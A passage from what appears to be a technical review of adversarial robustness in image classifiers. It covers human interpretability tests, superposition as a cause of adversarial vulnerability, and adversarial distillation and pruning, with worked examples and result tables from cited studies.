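CLIP networks learn to match images with captions, in this case from 400 million pairs. The comparison between ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50 is the best evidence about size alone, and it showed no practically relevant difference. But both of those networks had ordinary training, and the experiment included only one robust network, so the results do not show whether size affects the interpretability of robust networks.

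The scores of around 80% also overstate how well people understood the units, because the two new photographs were those that activated each unit most and least in the whole dataset. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks with slightly less extreme photographs. Scores fell sharply with real examples and almost to chance with synthetic ones.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another problem with this test. They replaced the strongly activating example images with images from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about what the unit detects. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, because they could still rule out one photograph that resembled the images that did not activate the unit. The original scores were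 83% for the ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer, so the transformer's score was further above its new baseline, by 27 points compared with 23.

Colin and colleagues designed two tests without this shortcut. In one, participants clicked where they expected a feature to be active in a new image, and in the other they described the feature in words. The features came from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split a layer's activity into many features, with only a few active at once. The study covered six vision transformers, none adversarially trained, and analysed about 13,400 responses.

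Two of the six networks, ViT-S and ViT-B, learned from labelled images and differ mainly in width. ViT-B is twice as wide and has about four times as many parameters. It scored 86 on the clicking test, where chance is 50, compared with 80.3 for ViT-S. People also agreed slightly more in their descriptions of its features (0.519 compared with 0.493). The descriptions fitted the images equally well for both. This is modest evidence that size can help, but with only one network of each size, the difference could be partly due to chance variation between training runs.

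The other four models were about the size of ViT-B but had different training data and objectives. Their features were all less interpretable than ViT-B's, with clicking scores from 71 to 79.7. The gap between the best and worst scores among the five models of this size was more than twice the gap between ViT-S and ViT-B. Comparing models that differ in both training and size can therefore easily hide an effect of size or produce a false one.

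None of this refutes Olah's conjecture. GoogLeNet was the oldest network Zimmermann and colleagues tested, so their experiment did not cover the step from AlexNet to GoogLeNet. The poor scores of newer models could fall on the last part of Olah's curve, and Colin and colleagues suggest that some models may have developed "superhuman" features that people cannot readily understand. But the conjecture is hard to test without an independent way to tell where interpretability should peak, because either a rise or a fall could fit it.

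Across their six models, Colin and colleagues found that features were easier to understand when they were active in only a small part of the image. Robust networks have more channels that are active almost everywhere, which might make those channels harder to interpret. However, the two findings concern different kinds of unit, and Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable link between concentrated activity and interpretability among individual units.

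Testing robust networks at several widths with human participants would be expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that scoring every unit in GoogLeNet alone would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduces an automated score that correlates well with the human results. The project's website, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, gives scores for all units of 835 models. Because the method is modelled on the earlier test, it may share the uneven baselines that Colin and colleagues found.

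## Does sharing neurons between many features make a network fragile?

Duplicate channels use up part of a robust network's capacity. Ordinary networks, by contrast, often store more features than they have neurons, which is called superposition. The features then overlap, so activity in one interferes with the network's readout of the others. If adversarial examples work by exploiting this interference, a robust network has to share each neuron among fewer features, so it needs more neurons to store the same features. That would help explain why adversarial training works better on large networks.

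### Many features in a narrow layer

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the effect in a network simple enough to inspect completely. Its input is a list of *n* numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. Each number is zero with probability *S* and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a layer of *m* neurons, with *m* smaller than *n*, and then tries to reconstruct it:

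$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b).$$

Column *i* of the weight matrix *W* is the direction that represents feature *i* in the space of neuron activity. The biases *b* shift each output up or down before the ReLU. Training minimises the squared difference between *x* and *x*′, with errors on more important features counting more.

Without the ReLU, the network performs best when it represents only the *m* most important features, each in its own perpendicular direction. With the ReLU, what it represents depends on sparsity, or how rarely the features are active. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five features and two neurons. When the features were always active, the network represented only the two most important ones. At 80% sparsity it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, arranged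 as a pentagon.

Sharing neurons works well for rare features because they seldom interfere with each other. A single active feature produces false signals in the outputs of the features that overlap with it, but ReLU removes the negative signals, and a negative bias can cancel small positive ones. Larger errors arise when several overlapping features are active together, which rarely happens in sparse data. A layer also has room for many such features, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

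### How an attack exploits the overlap

An attacker can create the combinations that ordinary data lack. Suppose feature 1 has the direction (1, 0) and feature 2 has the direction (0.6, 0.8). If their strengths are $x_1$ and $x_2$, the output for feature 1, before the bias and ReLU, is

$$x_1+0.6\,x_2 .$$

Raising $x_2$ by 0.1 moves this output by 0.06, although feature 1 hasn't changed. An attacker who can change both strengths by 0.1 can move it by 0.16, but could move it by only 0.1 if the directions were perpendicular. The effect grows with the number of features. If feature 1 has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 100 others, an attacker who can change every strength by 0.1 can move its output by 0.1 + 100 × 0.01 = 1.1, which is 11 times as far as without overlap.

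Elhage and colleagues measured this vulnerability with attacks whose Euclidean length was 10% of the average input's. Gradient descent worked poorly on very sparse inputs, where most ReLU outputs were stuck at zero and gave no gradient. They therefore calculated the best attack on each feature from the weights and used the most damaging one. As superposition formed, vulnerability rose to more than three times that of a model without it. It closely followed the number of features per dimension,

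$$\frac{\lVert W\rVert_F^2}{m},$$

where $\lVert W\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. This sum roughly counts the features, because the direction of each represented feature has a length of about 1.

The pentagon suggests why the two quantities move together. One feature's output depends on the five inputs with weights of 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The vector of these weights has a length of 1.58, so an attack of a given length can move the output 1.58 times as far as it could without overlap. The square of 1.58 is 2.5, the number of features per dimension. The same relation holds for any set of unit-length directions spread evenly through the space.

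If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce superposition. The network would then represent fewer features, which could explain why robust networks are less accurate and easier to interpret. Elhage and colleagues briefly tested this in their toy model. Superposition fell, but it disappeared completely only when the attack vectors were 80% as long as the input vectors. They hesitated to say how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice.

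### From correlation to intervention

The correlation in the toy model could have another cause, because Elhage and colleagues increased superposition by making the features sparser, which also changed the test data. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the experiment with 100 features and 20 neurons. With the original attack, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99. With a gradient attack that avoids the problem of stuck outputs, vulnerability again rose with superposition, apart from a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis argue that sparser data should, if anything, make attacks harder, because fewer outputs are active and able to pass on a gradient. However, they too varied superposition only by varying sparsity.

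Their second experiment tested the reverse effect, of robustness on superposition. They kept the data the same and trained new models on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these models had fewer features per dimension than the ordinary ones, so adversarial training had reduced superposition. Many of the robust models were also more robust than expected from their remaining superposition, which led Gorton and Lewis to suspect that some arrangements of features are less vulnerable to attack than others.

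A small example from Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, shows how the arrangement can matter. Their toy classifier receives separate evidence for each class and passes it through a narrow layer, in which each class has a direction $v_i$. To turn class 1 into class 2, the most effective attack changes the evidence for class *i* in proportion to

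$$v_i\cdot(v_2-v_1).$$

Suppose two models each have three classes and two neurons, with $v_1$ = (1, 0) and $v_2$ = (0, 1). In model A, the third direction is (0.71, 0.71), and the best attack on the choice between classes 1 and 2 changes the evidence for the three classes in the proportions −1, 1 and 0. In model B, the third direction is (0.71, −0.71), and the proportions are −1, 1 and −1.41. The attack on model B changes the evidence for class 3 the most, although that evidence should not affect the choice. Both models have 1.5 features per neuron, but an attack of the same length shifts the balance between classes 1 and 2 about 1.4 times as far in model B as in model A.

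Stevinson and colleagues also varied the number of classes and neurons separately. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.2.

| Width of the layer | 1 class per neuron | 2 classes per neuron | 3 classes per neuron | 4 classes per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 neurons | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 neurons | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Robust accuracy falls as more classes share each neuron. The added difficulty of having more classes can't fully explain this, because robust accuracy is 87.2% with ten classes and five neurons but only 11.1% with eight classes and two neurons. At the same ratio of classes to neurons, the wider layer also has higher robust accuracy whenever classes have to share. In this toy task, adding neurons can therefore make a network more robust without adversarial training.

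Adversarial training appears to reduce superposition by removing the features that an attack can most easily overwrite. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* reports an experiment with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, whose maximum strengths were 6 and 0.2. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested, while an ordinary model dropped none at the two highest levels. The set-up largely explains this clean split, because attacks were 10% as long as the average input, or roughly 1, which is several times the strength of any weak feature. The experiment also left out sparsities of 98% and above, where both kinds of model kept every feature, so adversarial training doesn't always reduce the number of features even in the toy model.

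### Evidence from real image classifiers

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so researchers must measure superposition indirectly. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders to reconstruct the layer activity of ResNet-18s that Salman and colleagues had trained on ImageNet with different attack budgets. Each autoencoder used a fixed number of active features. The reconstruction error was smaller for more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, since an autoencoder should have more trouble separating features that overlap heavily.

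They could think of no other change in the network that would lower the error, but the duplicate channels that Carletti and colleagues found in robust networks might do so. An autoencoder can reconstruct several copies of a channel from a single feature, so duplication could make the activity easier to reconstruct even if the distinct features overlapped as much as before.

Gorton and Lewis also found that attacks activate more features. In the last stage of a ResNet-18, an average of 126 autoencoder features were active for clean images and 351 for images attacked with PGD. This increase is consistent with PGD pushing on many overlapping features at once. But an autoencoder may need extra features for any activity that differs from its training data, and a one-step attack raised the average only to 128.

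Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition in a real network and observe the effect on robustness. Stevinson and colleagues did this for one layer, training vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and inserting a layer of 2, 3, 5 or 10 neurons just before the ten class scores. The class directions had to overlap heavily with two neurons but could be nearly perpendicular with ten, and their average overlap fell from 0.61 to 0.12.

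The overlap affected the form of the attacks. With two neurons, an attack that turned a truck into a car also raised or lowered the scores of unrelated classes, and the class directions predicted these changes well (a correlation of 0.89). With ten neurons, the correlation was only 0.16. But robustness hardly changed. Accuracy under PGD at 2/255 was 11.5% with two neurons and 13.8% with ten, while clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%.

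Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that the vulnerability isn't just a result of low capacity. The figures also show that removing most of the overlap in the last layer left the network almost as fragile as before, which suggests that this overlap isn't the main cause. Superposition in earlier layers could still be responsible. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to create vulnerability, and they accept that there are other causes.

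In transformers without the narrow layer, stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation between class directions and attacks rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Strong regularisation can thus force features to share dimensions even in a wide layer, which complicates the case Galloway and colleagues made for weight decay in small networks. However, these networks had ordinary training, and the correlation describes the pattern of successful attacks, not how often attacks succeed.

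### Counting effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, proposed a measure that doesn't require knowledge of the true features. They train a sparse autoencoder on the activity of one layer and record how strongly each of its features responds to many inputs. If $z_{i,s}$ is the activity of feature *i* on input *s*, that feature's share of the total is

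$$p_i=\frac{\sum_s |z_{i,s}|}{\sum_j\sum_s |z_{j,s}|} .$$

The entropy of these shares measures how evenly the activity is spread over the features:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i .$$

The number of effective features is $F=e^{H}$. If all the features have equal shares, *F* is simply their number, and if one feature accounts for nearly all the activity, *F* is close to 1. Dividing by the number of neurons, *N*, gives the measure of superposition:

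$$\psi=\frac{F}{N} .$$

Bereska and colleagues interpret *F* as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference. A ψ above 1 therefore means that some of the layer's features must interfere with each other.

Suppose an autoencoder finds four features in a layer of two neurons, and they account for 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 of the layer's activity. The entropy of these shares is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 3 × 0.1 ln 0.1, or about 0.94, which gives *F* ≈ 2.56 and ψ ≈ 1.28. With four equal shares, *F* would be 4 and ψ would be 2. The three weaker features count for less because they account for less of the layer's activity.

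To test the measure, Bereska and colleagues applied it to 100 toy models that represented 20 features with five neurons. Its results correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated directly from the models' weights.

### When adversarial training adds features

Bereska and colleagues then tested the prediction that adversarial training reduces superposition. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, they trained fully connected and convolutional networks to distinguish between two and ten classes. Some networks had several layers. Those with one hidden layer had 8, 32, 128 or 512 units if fully connected, or 8, 16, 32 or 64 filters if convolutional. For CIFAR-10, they used ResNet-18 at a quarter, half, one and two times its normal width.

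They trained the networks with PGD at budgets of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and counted effective features on both clean and attacked images. For each condition, they fitted a straight line to the count against the budget and divided its slope by the count at a budget of zero. A resulting value of −1 means a network trained at 0.3 has 30% fewer effective features than one with ordinary training. For networks with several layers, they averaged the slopes and gave more weight to layers with more parameters.

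| Change in the experiment | Change in the slope |
|---|---|
| One step up in the number of classes (2, 3, 5, 10) | −0.745 |
| Fashion-MNIST instead of MNIST | −1.467 |
| Networks with one hidden layer, per unit of log width | +0.220 |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, per unit of log width | +31.0 |

The slope was lower for harder tasks and higher for wider networks. Adversarial training reduced the number of features on every task in networks with 8 hidden units, but increased it in networks with 512, even on ten-class tasks. In the deeper networks, the number rose by up to a factor of two on two-class tasks and fell by up to 60% on ten-class tasks.

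Bereska and colleagues describe two regimes. In the abundance regime, the network has more capacity than the task needs, and adversarial training adds features. In the scarcity regime, the task is hard for a network of that size, and adversarial training removes features. Some results don't fit this division neatly. On three-class tasks, a budget of 0.1 often increased the number of features while 0.3 reduced it, and some fully connected networks had fewer features on two classes than on three. Bereska and colleagues have no explanation for these exceptions.

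ResNet-18 showed both effects. The first layers lost up to half of their effective features, the middle layers changed little, and the deep layers ended up with as many as four times the features they had before. At a quarter of the normal width, the gain in the deep layers disappeared and the loss in the early layers was smaller. Bereska and colleagues suggest that early layers respond to fine detail that an attack can easily alter, while later layers respond to content that is harder to change. The last layers also hold most of ResNet-18's parameters, so the average slope mostly reflects their gains and hides the losses in the early layers.

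The slopes for ResNet-18 are not comparable with the others. At double width the slope was close to 80, which would mean 25 times as many features at a budget of 0.3, far above the fourfold gain in the deep layers. The CIFAR-10 attack also took ten steps of 2/255, which add up to only 0.078. So the budgets in this experiment were probably much smaller than 0.1, which would make the slopes per unit of budget much larger. This doesn't affect the trend with width, but that trend is based on only four widths.

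### Can both accounts be right?

These results contradict the claim that adversarial training always reduces the number of features. They are weaker evidence against the idea that interference makes networks fragile, because a wide layer can add features without sharing neurons. Suppose adversarial training raises the effective features in a 512-neuron layer from 100 to 200. Then ψ rises only from 0.20 to 0.39, so by Bereska and colleagues' definition the layer has no superposition before or after. They compared *F* with its value under ordinary training, and that ratio can rise while ψ stays below 1.

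Even above that level, the features could move into a safer arrangement. In the three-class example, an attack could shift the decision further in one model than in another with the same number of features per neuron. Gorton and Lewis's toy models were also more robust after adversarial training than their number of features per dimension implied. A count such as *F* doesn't measure which features overlap, so it can rise while the most harmful interference falls.

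The narrowest networks may lose features partly because small networks can collapse under adversarial training. A collapsed network gives every image the same label, so it needs hardly any features.

The two findings on ResNet-18 could also both be correct. Gorton and Lewis studied networks that had to separate the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, which demands much more of the same architecture than separating the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Capacity might therefore be scarce for ImageNet and abundant for CIFAR-10. But one group measured reconstruction error and the other measured entropy, so the disagreement could also come from the methods. Applying both measures to the same networks would help settle this.

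Either way, the result depends on the autoencoder. In the earlier example with two neurons, suppose a larger autoencoder splits the feature with a share of 0.7 into two with shares of 0.35 each. *F* then rises from 2.56 to 4.16 and ψ from 1.28 to 2.08, although the network is the same. Bereska and colleagues found that as they enlarged the autoencoder, the count levelled off if the penalty on activity was strong enough, but kept growing if the penalty was weak. They recommend using the measure only to compare networks under identical settings.

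Using identical settings may not be enough to make the comparison fair. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues proved that standard sparse autoencoders generally fail to recover the true features, because they shrink some and lose others entirely. The comparison is still fair if these errors are about the same in both networks. But robust networks have more channels that are active almost everywhere, so their activity may be less suited to a method that assumes sparse features.

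A higher count also doesn't mean that the features are more meaningful. The calculation uses only the strength of each feature's activity, so a feature that detects a dog's ear and one that detects a speckled pattern contribute equally if their shares are equal. Having fewer features therefore can't by itself explain why the features of robust networks look more recognisable, at least in the abundance regime. Bereska and colleagues suggest that richer, more recognisable features may replace uninterpretable shortcuts in that regime, but they didn't test this.

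The two accounts lead to much the same prediction for small networks. A narrow network has no spare neurons for additional robust features, so it can become robust mainly by giving up fragile ones, including some that help it classify clean images. Galloway and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 fit this prediction, since their small network's accuracy fell much further behind a large network's on clean images than under attack.

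## Can distillation or pruning give a small network the robustness of a large one?

Researchers have two main ways to turn a large robust network into a small one. In adversarial distillation, a small network (the student) trains under attack to match the outputs of a robust network (the teacher). In adversarial pruning, researchers remove most of the large network's weights. Both methods also help show whether small networks do badly in ordinary adversarial training because of their architecture or because of the training.

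### How adversarial distillation works

Ordinary distillation, a common way to compress networks, trains a student to match a teacher's outputs on clean images. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, found that a student can inherit little robustness this way, even from an adversarially trained teacher. Their method, ARD, therefore attacks the student during training. It repeats three steps for each batch of images:

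1. The teacher, whose weights stay fixed, gives its class probabilities *T*(*x*) for each clean image *x*.
2. PGD changes the image within the perturbation budget to mislead the student, which gives *x*′.
3. The student's weights are adjusted to lower the loss

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(S(x),y)+\alpha\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x')\big).$$

*DARD* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a loss of essentially this form. CE is the cross-entropy between the student's output *S*(*x*) and the true label *y*. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities under attack are from the teacher's on the clean image. The weight α balances the two terms. Both networks divide their class scores by the temperature τ before converting them to probabilities, so a higher τ makes the probabilities more even.

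Suppose the teacher gives an image probabilities of 0.7 for "cat", 0.2 for "dog" and 0.1 for "truck", and the attack moves the student's probabilities to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.21. It reaches zero only when the attacked student matches all three of the teacher's probabilities, including how plausible "dog" is, which the true label "cat" doesn't show.

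Goldblum and colleagues distilled a wide ResNet teacher into a MobileNetV2 student with one-twentieth as many parameters. On CIFAR-100, the student was nearly as robust as its teacher, which had a robust accuracy of 28.36%.

Later methods mostly change which outputs the student has to match and on which images. RSLAD (2021) replaces the true labels with the teacher's probabilities. In IAD, as *Faithful Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes it, the student relies only partly on the teacher, depending on how reliable the teacher seems on each attacked image. AdaAD searches for the altered image on which the teacher's and student's outputs differ most. IGDM also transfers information about the teacher's gradients.

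Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, use two altered images. Their method, CGARD, searches for an image $x_S$ for the student and an image $x_T$ for the teacher, both within the budget, so that the two networks' outputs differ as much as possible. The teacher's loss on $x_T$ may not exceed its loss on the clean image. The student then minimises

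$$0.3\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x_T)\,\|\,S(x_S)\big)+0.7\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x_S)\,\|\,S(x_S)\big).$$

For a teacher with a given Lipschitz constant, a lower loss guarantees a greater distance to the decision boundary, so the constraint should make the teacher's output at $x_T$ a safer target.

### How much of the gap distillation closes

Li and colleagues trained two small architectures on CIFAR-10 with several methods and tested them with AutoAttack at 8/255. The teacher was a WRN-34-10, which has about four times as many parameters as ResNet-18. It was trained with squeeze training, a form of adversarial training that also uses altered images with unusually low loss.

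| Training | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 48.04% | 45.11% |
| Squeeze training, no teacher | 50.01% | 47.12% |
| ARD | 50.01% | 48.67% |
| RSLAD | 51.49% | 50.28% |
| CGARD | 52.46% | 50.86% |
| The WRN-34-10 teacher itself | 54.33% | 54.33% |

With PGD training, ResNet-18 is 6.3 points behind the teacher, and CGARD closes 4.4 of those points. For the smaller MobileNet-V2, it closes 5.8 of 9.2 points. Squeeze training alone adds two points to each small network, so some of this gain doesn't depend on the teacher's size. When the small and large networks both use squeeze training, ResNet-18 is 4.3 points behind, and distillation closes a little over half of that gap.

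The differences among the distillation methods are less certain. CGARD beat AdaAD on ResNet-18 by only 0.44 points, and Li and colleagues do not report variation between runs. Distillation can also fail to help. In an experiment by Zou and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained with ARD reached 45.78% robust accuracy, slightly below the 46.63% from adversarial training, while their own method reached 47.75%. Their teacher was a ResNet-56, a deep but narrow network with fewer than a million parameters in its standard form.

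The small architecture can exceed the teacher's 54.33%. The ResNet-18 that Gowal and colleagues trained on generated images, without a teacher, reached 58.50% under the same test. More training data improved this architecture more than any distillation method in the table did.

### Why a more robust teacher can produce a worse student

In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2025) found that a more robust teacher can produce a less robust student. A ResNet-18 reached 44.07% accuracy under AutoAttack when distilled from a WRN-94-16 with 73.71% robust accuracy, but 52.21% when distilled from a WRN-34-10 with 56.94% robust accuracy.

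The RSLAD paper had already reported that a student's robustness rises with the teacher's only up to a point and then falls. This was usually attributed to a capacity gap, meaning that a very large teacher computes something too complicated for the student to imitate, but the teacher's size predicts the student's robustness poorly. Using RSLAD, Lee and Chung distilled ResNet-18s from two WRN-70-16 teachers with similar robust accuracy, 64.20% and 66.10%. The students reached 50.94% and 38.40%, respectively.

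Lee and Chung (2026) attribute the difference to the teacher's confidence on the robustly unlearnable set, the training images that every copy of the student's architecture gets wrong at its best epoch. Their theoretical model has two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and two robust features, **u** and **v**. Each image consists of several patches. One patch contains the signal, which is **u** or **v** multiplied by the label and a fixed strength, and the others contain random noise. The student is a network with one hidden layer whose weights are always perpendicular to **v**, so it cannot detect **v** and can learn only the images that contain **u**.

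Both teachers in the model are robust and confident on images with **u**. One cannot detect **v** either, so it gives each class a probability of 50% on unlearnable images. The other uses **v** to classify those images confidently too. This makes it a better classifier, but distilling from it works less well.

The reason lies in the gradient of the loss. Let *z* be the attacked student's output multiplied by the true label, so that a positive *z* is a correct answer. Let *q* be the probability that the teacher gives to the true label. The distillation loss for one image is

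$$q\log(1+e^{-z})+(1-q)\log(1+e^{z}),$$

and its slope with respect to *z* is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}-q .$$

This slope is the student's probability for the true label minus the teacher's, so training adjusts the student until the two match. On learnable images, *q* is close to 1 with either teacher. The student soon learns **u**, and by *z* = 5 the slope has shrunk to about −0.007, so these images have little further effect on training.

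On unlearnable images, *z* stays near 0 and the student's probability stays near 0.5. The uncertain teacher also gives *q* = 0.5, so the slope is zero. With a confident teacher at *q* = 0.99, the slope is −0.49, almost the same as the −0.5 from the true label. The student can't use **v** to lower this loss, but it can learn to respond to the random noise in the image's other patches. In many dimensions, the noise patterns of different images are nearly perpendicular, so the student can memorise one image's noise without changing its answers on the rest.

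A memorised noise pattern almost never occurs by chance in new clean images, so it does no harm there. But an attacker can add it at full strength, with the sign that favours the wrong class, because the perturbation budget in the theoretical model is larger than the typical noise value. The student's response to the pattern can then outweigh its response to **u**.

Lee and Chung proved that the student learns **u** in every case. Its robust error on new learnable images tends to zero if the training set has no unlearnable images, or if the teacher is uncertain about them. If the training set has a few unlearnable images and the student learns from true labels or a confident teacher, the error is at least about 50%, no better than guessing. The guarantee for the uncertain teacher holds for a limited training time, which is longer than memorisation takes in the high-error cases.

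The proof's assumptions are far from the conditions of real images. It requires the number of input dimensions to be at least about the square of the number of training images, but CIFAR-10 has 3,072 dimensions and 50,000 images. It also requires the number of unlearnable images to grow no faster than the logarithm of the dimension, but ResNet-18 has 5,217 on CIFAR-10. During training, the attack may change only the patch that contains the signal. Lee and Chung consider this favourable to the student, but it also means that training never penalises reliance on noise elsewhere, which might make memorisation easier than it is in practice.

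### Evidence from CIFAR-10

Lee and Chung found the predicted pattern in real images. They distilled ResNet-18s from two teachers, reusing their CIFAR-10 training sets in which up to 20% of the images were unlearnable. With a confident teacher, the gap between robust training and test accuracy widened as the share of unlearnable images grew, as it did in plain adversarial training. With an uncertain teacher, robust test accuracy remained stable even at 20%. Robust training accuracy stayed below 100%, which suggests that the student did not fit the unlearnable images.

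Lee and Chung also tested whether a network learns anything useful from the unlearnable images. They shuffled the labels of only those images and trained a ResNet-18 with PGD. By the end, the network had memorised the shuffled labels, with almost 100% accuracy on those images under attack. Its robust accuracy on test images followed the same curve during training as with the correct labels. When they instead shuffled the labels of an equal number of learnable images, robust test accuracy fell considerably.

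This is good evidence that ResNet-18 treats the unlearnable images much like noise. The word "unlearnable" is imprecise, because the network has enough parameters to fit all of these images under attack, even with random labels, but fails to find a feature that would also work on new images.

The network could still recognise objects after robust overfitting. Between the best and last epochs of PGD training, it lost the ability to classify about 10% of the test images correctly under attack. The final network still labelled more than 95% of these images correctly when they were clean, but almost none when they were attacked at the full budget of 8/255. This fits the theory, in which the student keeps **u** and becomes vulnerable because of what else it memorises.

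In a further experiment with no capacity gap, Lee and Chung trained a ResNet-18, saved it at its best and last epochs, and used each version to teach a new ResNet-18. The best version reduced robust overfitting, while the last version made it worse. A teacher can therefore do harm even when it is no larger than its student. Its confidence may come from a feature the student cannot use, as in the theory, or from images the teacher has memorised.

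### Choosing a teacher by its uncertainty

These results suggest a rule for choosing teachers, which is to prefer those whose class probabilities have high entropy on the unlearnable set. Finding this set exactly would require many trained networks, so Lee and Chung approximate it with the images that a single PGD-trained network gets wrong at its best epoch. They attack those images using the student and calculate the teacher's average entropy on them. With ten classes, the entropy ranges from 0 for complete certainty to 2.30 for equal probabilities. Across 19 public robust models, the correlation between this measure and the student's robust accuracy was above 0.9, while the teacher's own robust accuracy was of no use for choosing a good teacher.

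They also compared two of these teachers across five distillation methods. Students of a WRN-70-16 with 66.10% robust accuracy and an entropy of 0.059 averaged 40.68% under AutoAttack, while students of a WRN-34-20 with 57.71% robust accuracy and an entropy of 1.882 averaged 50.59%.

Those figures come from the end of training, which exaggerates the effect of the teacher. Between their best epoch and the last, students of the confident teacher lost an average of 7.2 points of robust accuracy, and students of the uncertain teacher lost 0.5. The two groups finished 12.5 points apart under PGD, but adding back these losses puts their peaks about 6 points apart. Stopping at the best epoch would remove about half of the gap.

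The choice of teacher also matters less when the attack is weaker. At a budget of 2/255, ResNet-18 had only 38 unlearnable images, and four teachers with very different entropies produced students whose robust accuracies were within two points of one another. At 8/255, the same four teachers' students ranged from 41.85% to 55.47%.

### Attacks that do not transfer

Lee and Chung's 2025 paper offers a different explanation, based on whether an attack on the student also affects the teacher. Let $\delta_S$ be the perturbation that PGD finds against the student and $\delta_T$ the one it finds against the teacher. Lee and Chung call an image transferable if

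$$\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,T(x)\big)\ \ge\ \mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,T(x+\delta_T)\big).$$

An image is transferable if an attack built against the student moves the teacher's output closer to its output under the worst attack on the teacher itself than to its output on the clean image. Suppose a teacher gives "dog" a probability of 95% on a clean image and 60% under its own attack. If the student's attack lowers the teacher's probability to 70%, the image is transferable. If it lowers it only to 93%, the image is not, and the student has to match a teacher that the attack barely affects.

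The table shows both measures for four teachers. The students are ResNet-18s distilled with RSLAD, and accuracies are under AutoAttack.

| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Entropy on unlearnable images | Transferable images | Student's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 56.94% | 1.906 | 98.1% | 52.21% |
| WRN-70-16 | 64.20% | 1.582 | 67.7% | 50.94% |
| WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 0.872 | 19.9% | 44.07% |
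| WRN-28-10 | 63.38% | 0.198 | 14.9% | 41.08% |

Both measures rank the teachers in the same order as their students, so this comparison cannot distinguish between the explanations. The measures also overlap, since a teacher that stays confident under the student's attack has both low entropy and few transferable images. In the 2026 paper, Lee and Chung treat the lack of transfer as a symptom and confident labels on unlearnable images as the cause.

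There is separate evidence that the teacher's confidence itself harms the student. The 2025 paper gradually mixed the true labels into the outputs of the WRN-70-16 in the table, keeping the teacher otherwise the same. As the teacher's labels became more confident, the student's predictions under attack varied more between training sets and robust overfitting grew worse.

The 2025 paper also introduces a remedy called SAAD, which multiplies each image's distillation loss by the entropy of the teacher's output on the student's attacked image. In the two-class example, the image at 70% would get a weight of 0.61 and the one at 93% a weight of 0.25. This approximates the transfer condition without a separate attack on the teacher. With the WRN-94-16 teacher, SAAD raised the student's robust accuracy to 50.34%, from 44.94% with IGDM, the method it builds on. With a WRN-34-20 teacher that was already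 uncertain, accuracy rose only from 52.55% to 52.69%. Even with SAAD, the most robust teacher produced a worse student than an ordinary teacher with softer labels.

Both explanations predict that SAAD would work, because it reduces the weight of every image on which the teacher is confident. According to the 2026 theory, only the confident labels on unlearnable images do harm. Comparing SAAD with a method that reduces the weight of only those images would help decide between the explanations.

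### Pruning a robust network

A pruned network doesn't need to imitate a teacher, because it starts with the large network's weights. The simplest method removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. HYDRA (Sehwag et al., 2020) learns which weights to remove by measuring their effect on robustness.

*S2AP* (Piras, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure, which starts from an adversarially trained network and gives every weight an importance score, initially proportional to the weight's size. At each step, only the *k* weights with the highest scores stay active. The method attacks this reduced network, measures the loss, and adjusts the scores to lower it while keeping the weights fixed. A tiny change in a score usually leaves the selection the same, so the selection has no useful gradient, and the method treats its derivative as 1. Adversarial training then adjusts the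 remaining weights. A later method, HARP, also learns how many weights to remove from each layer.

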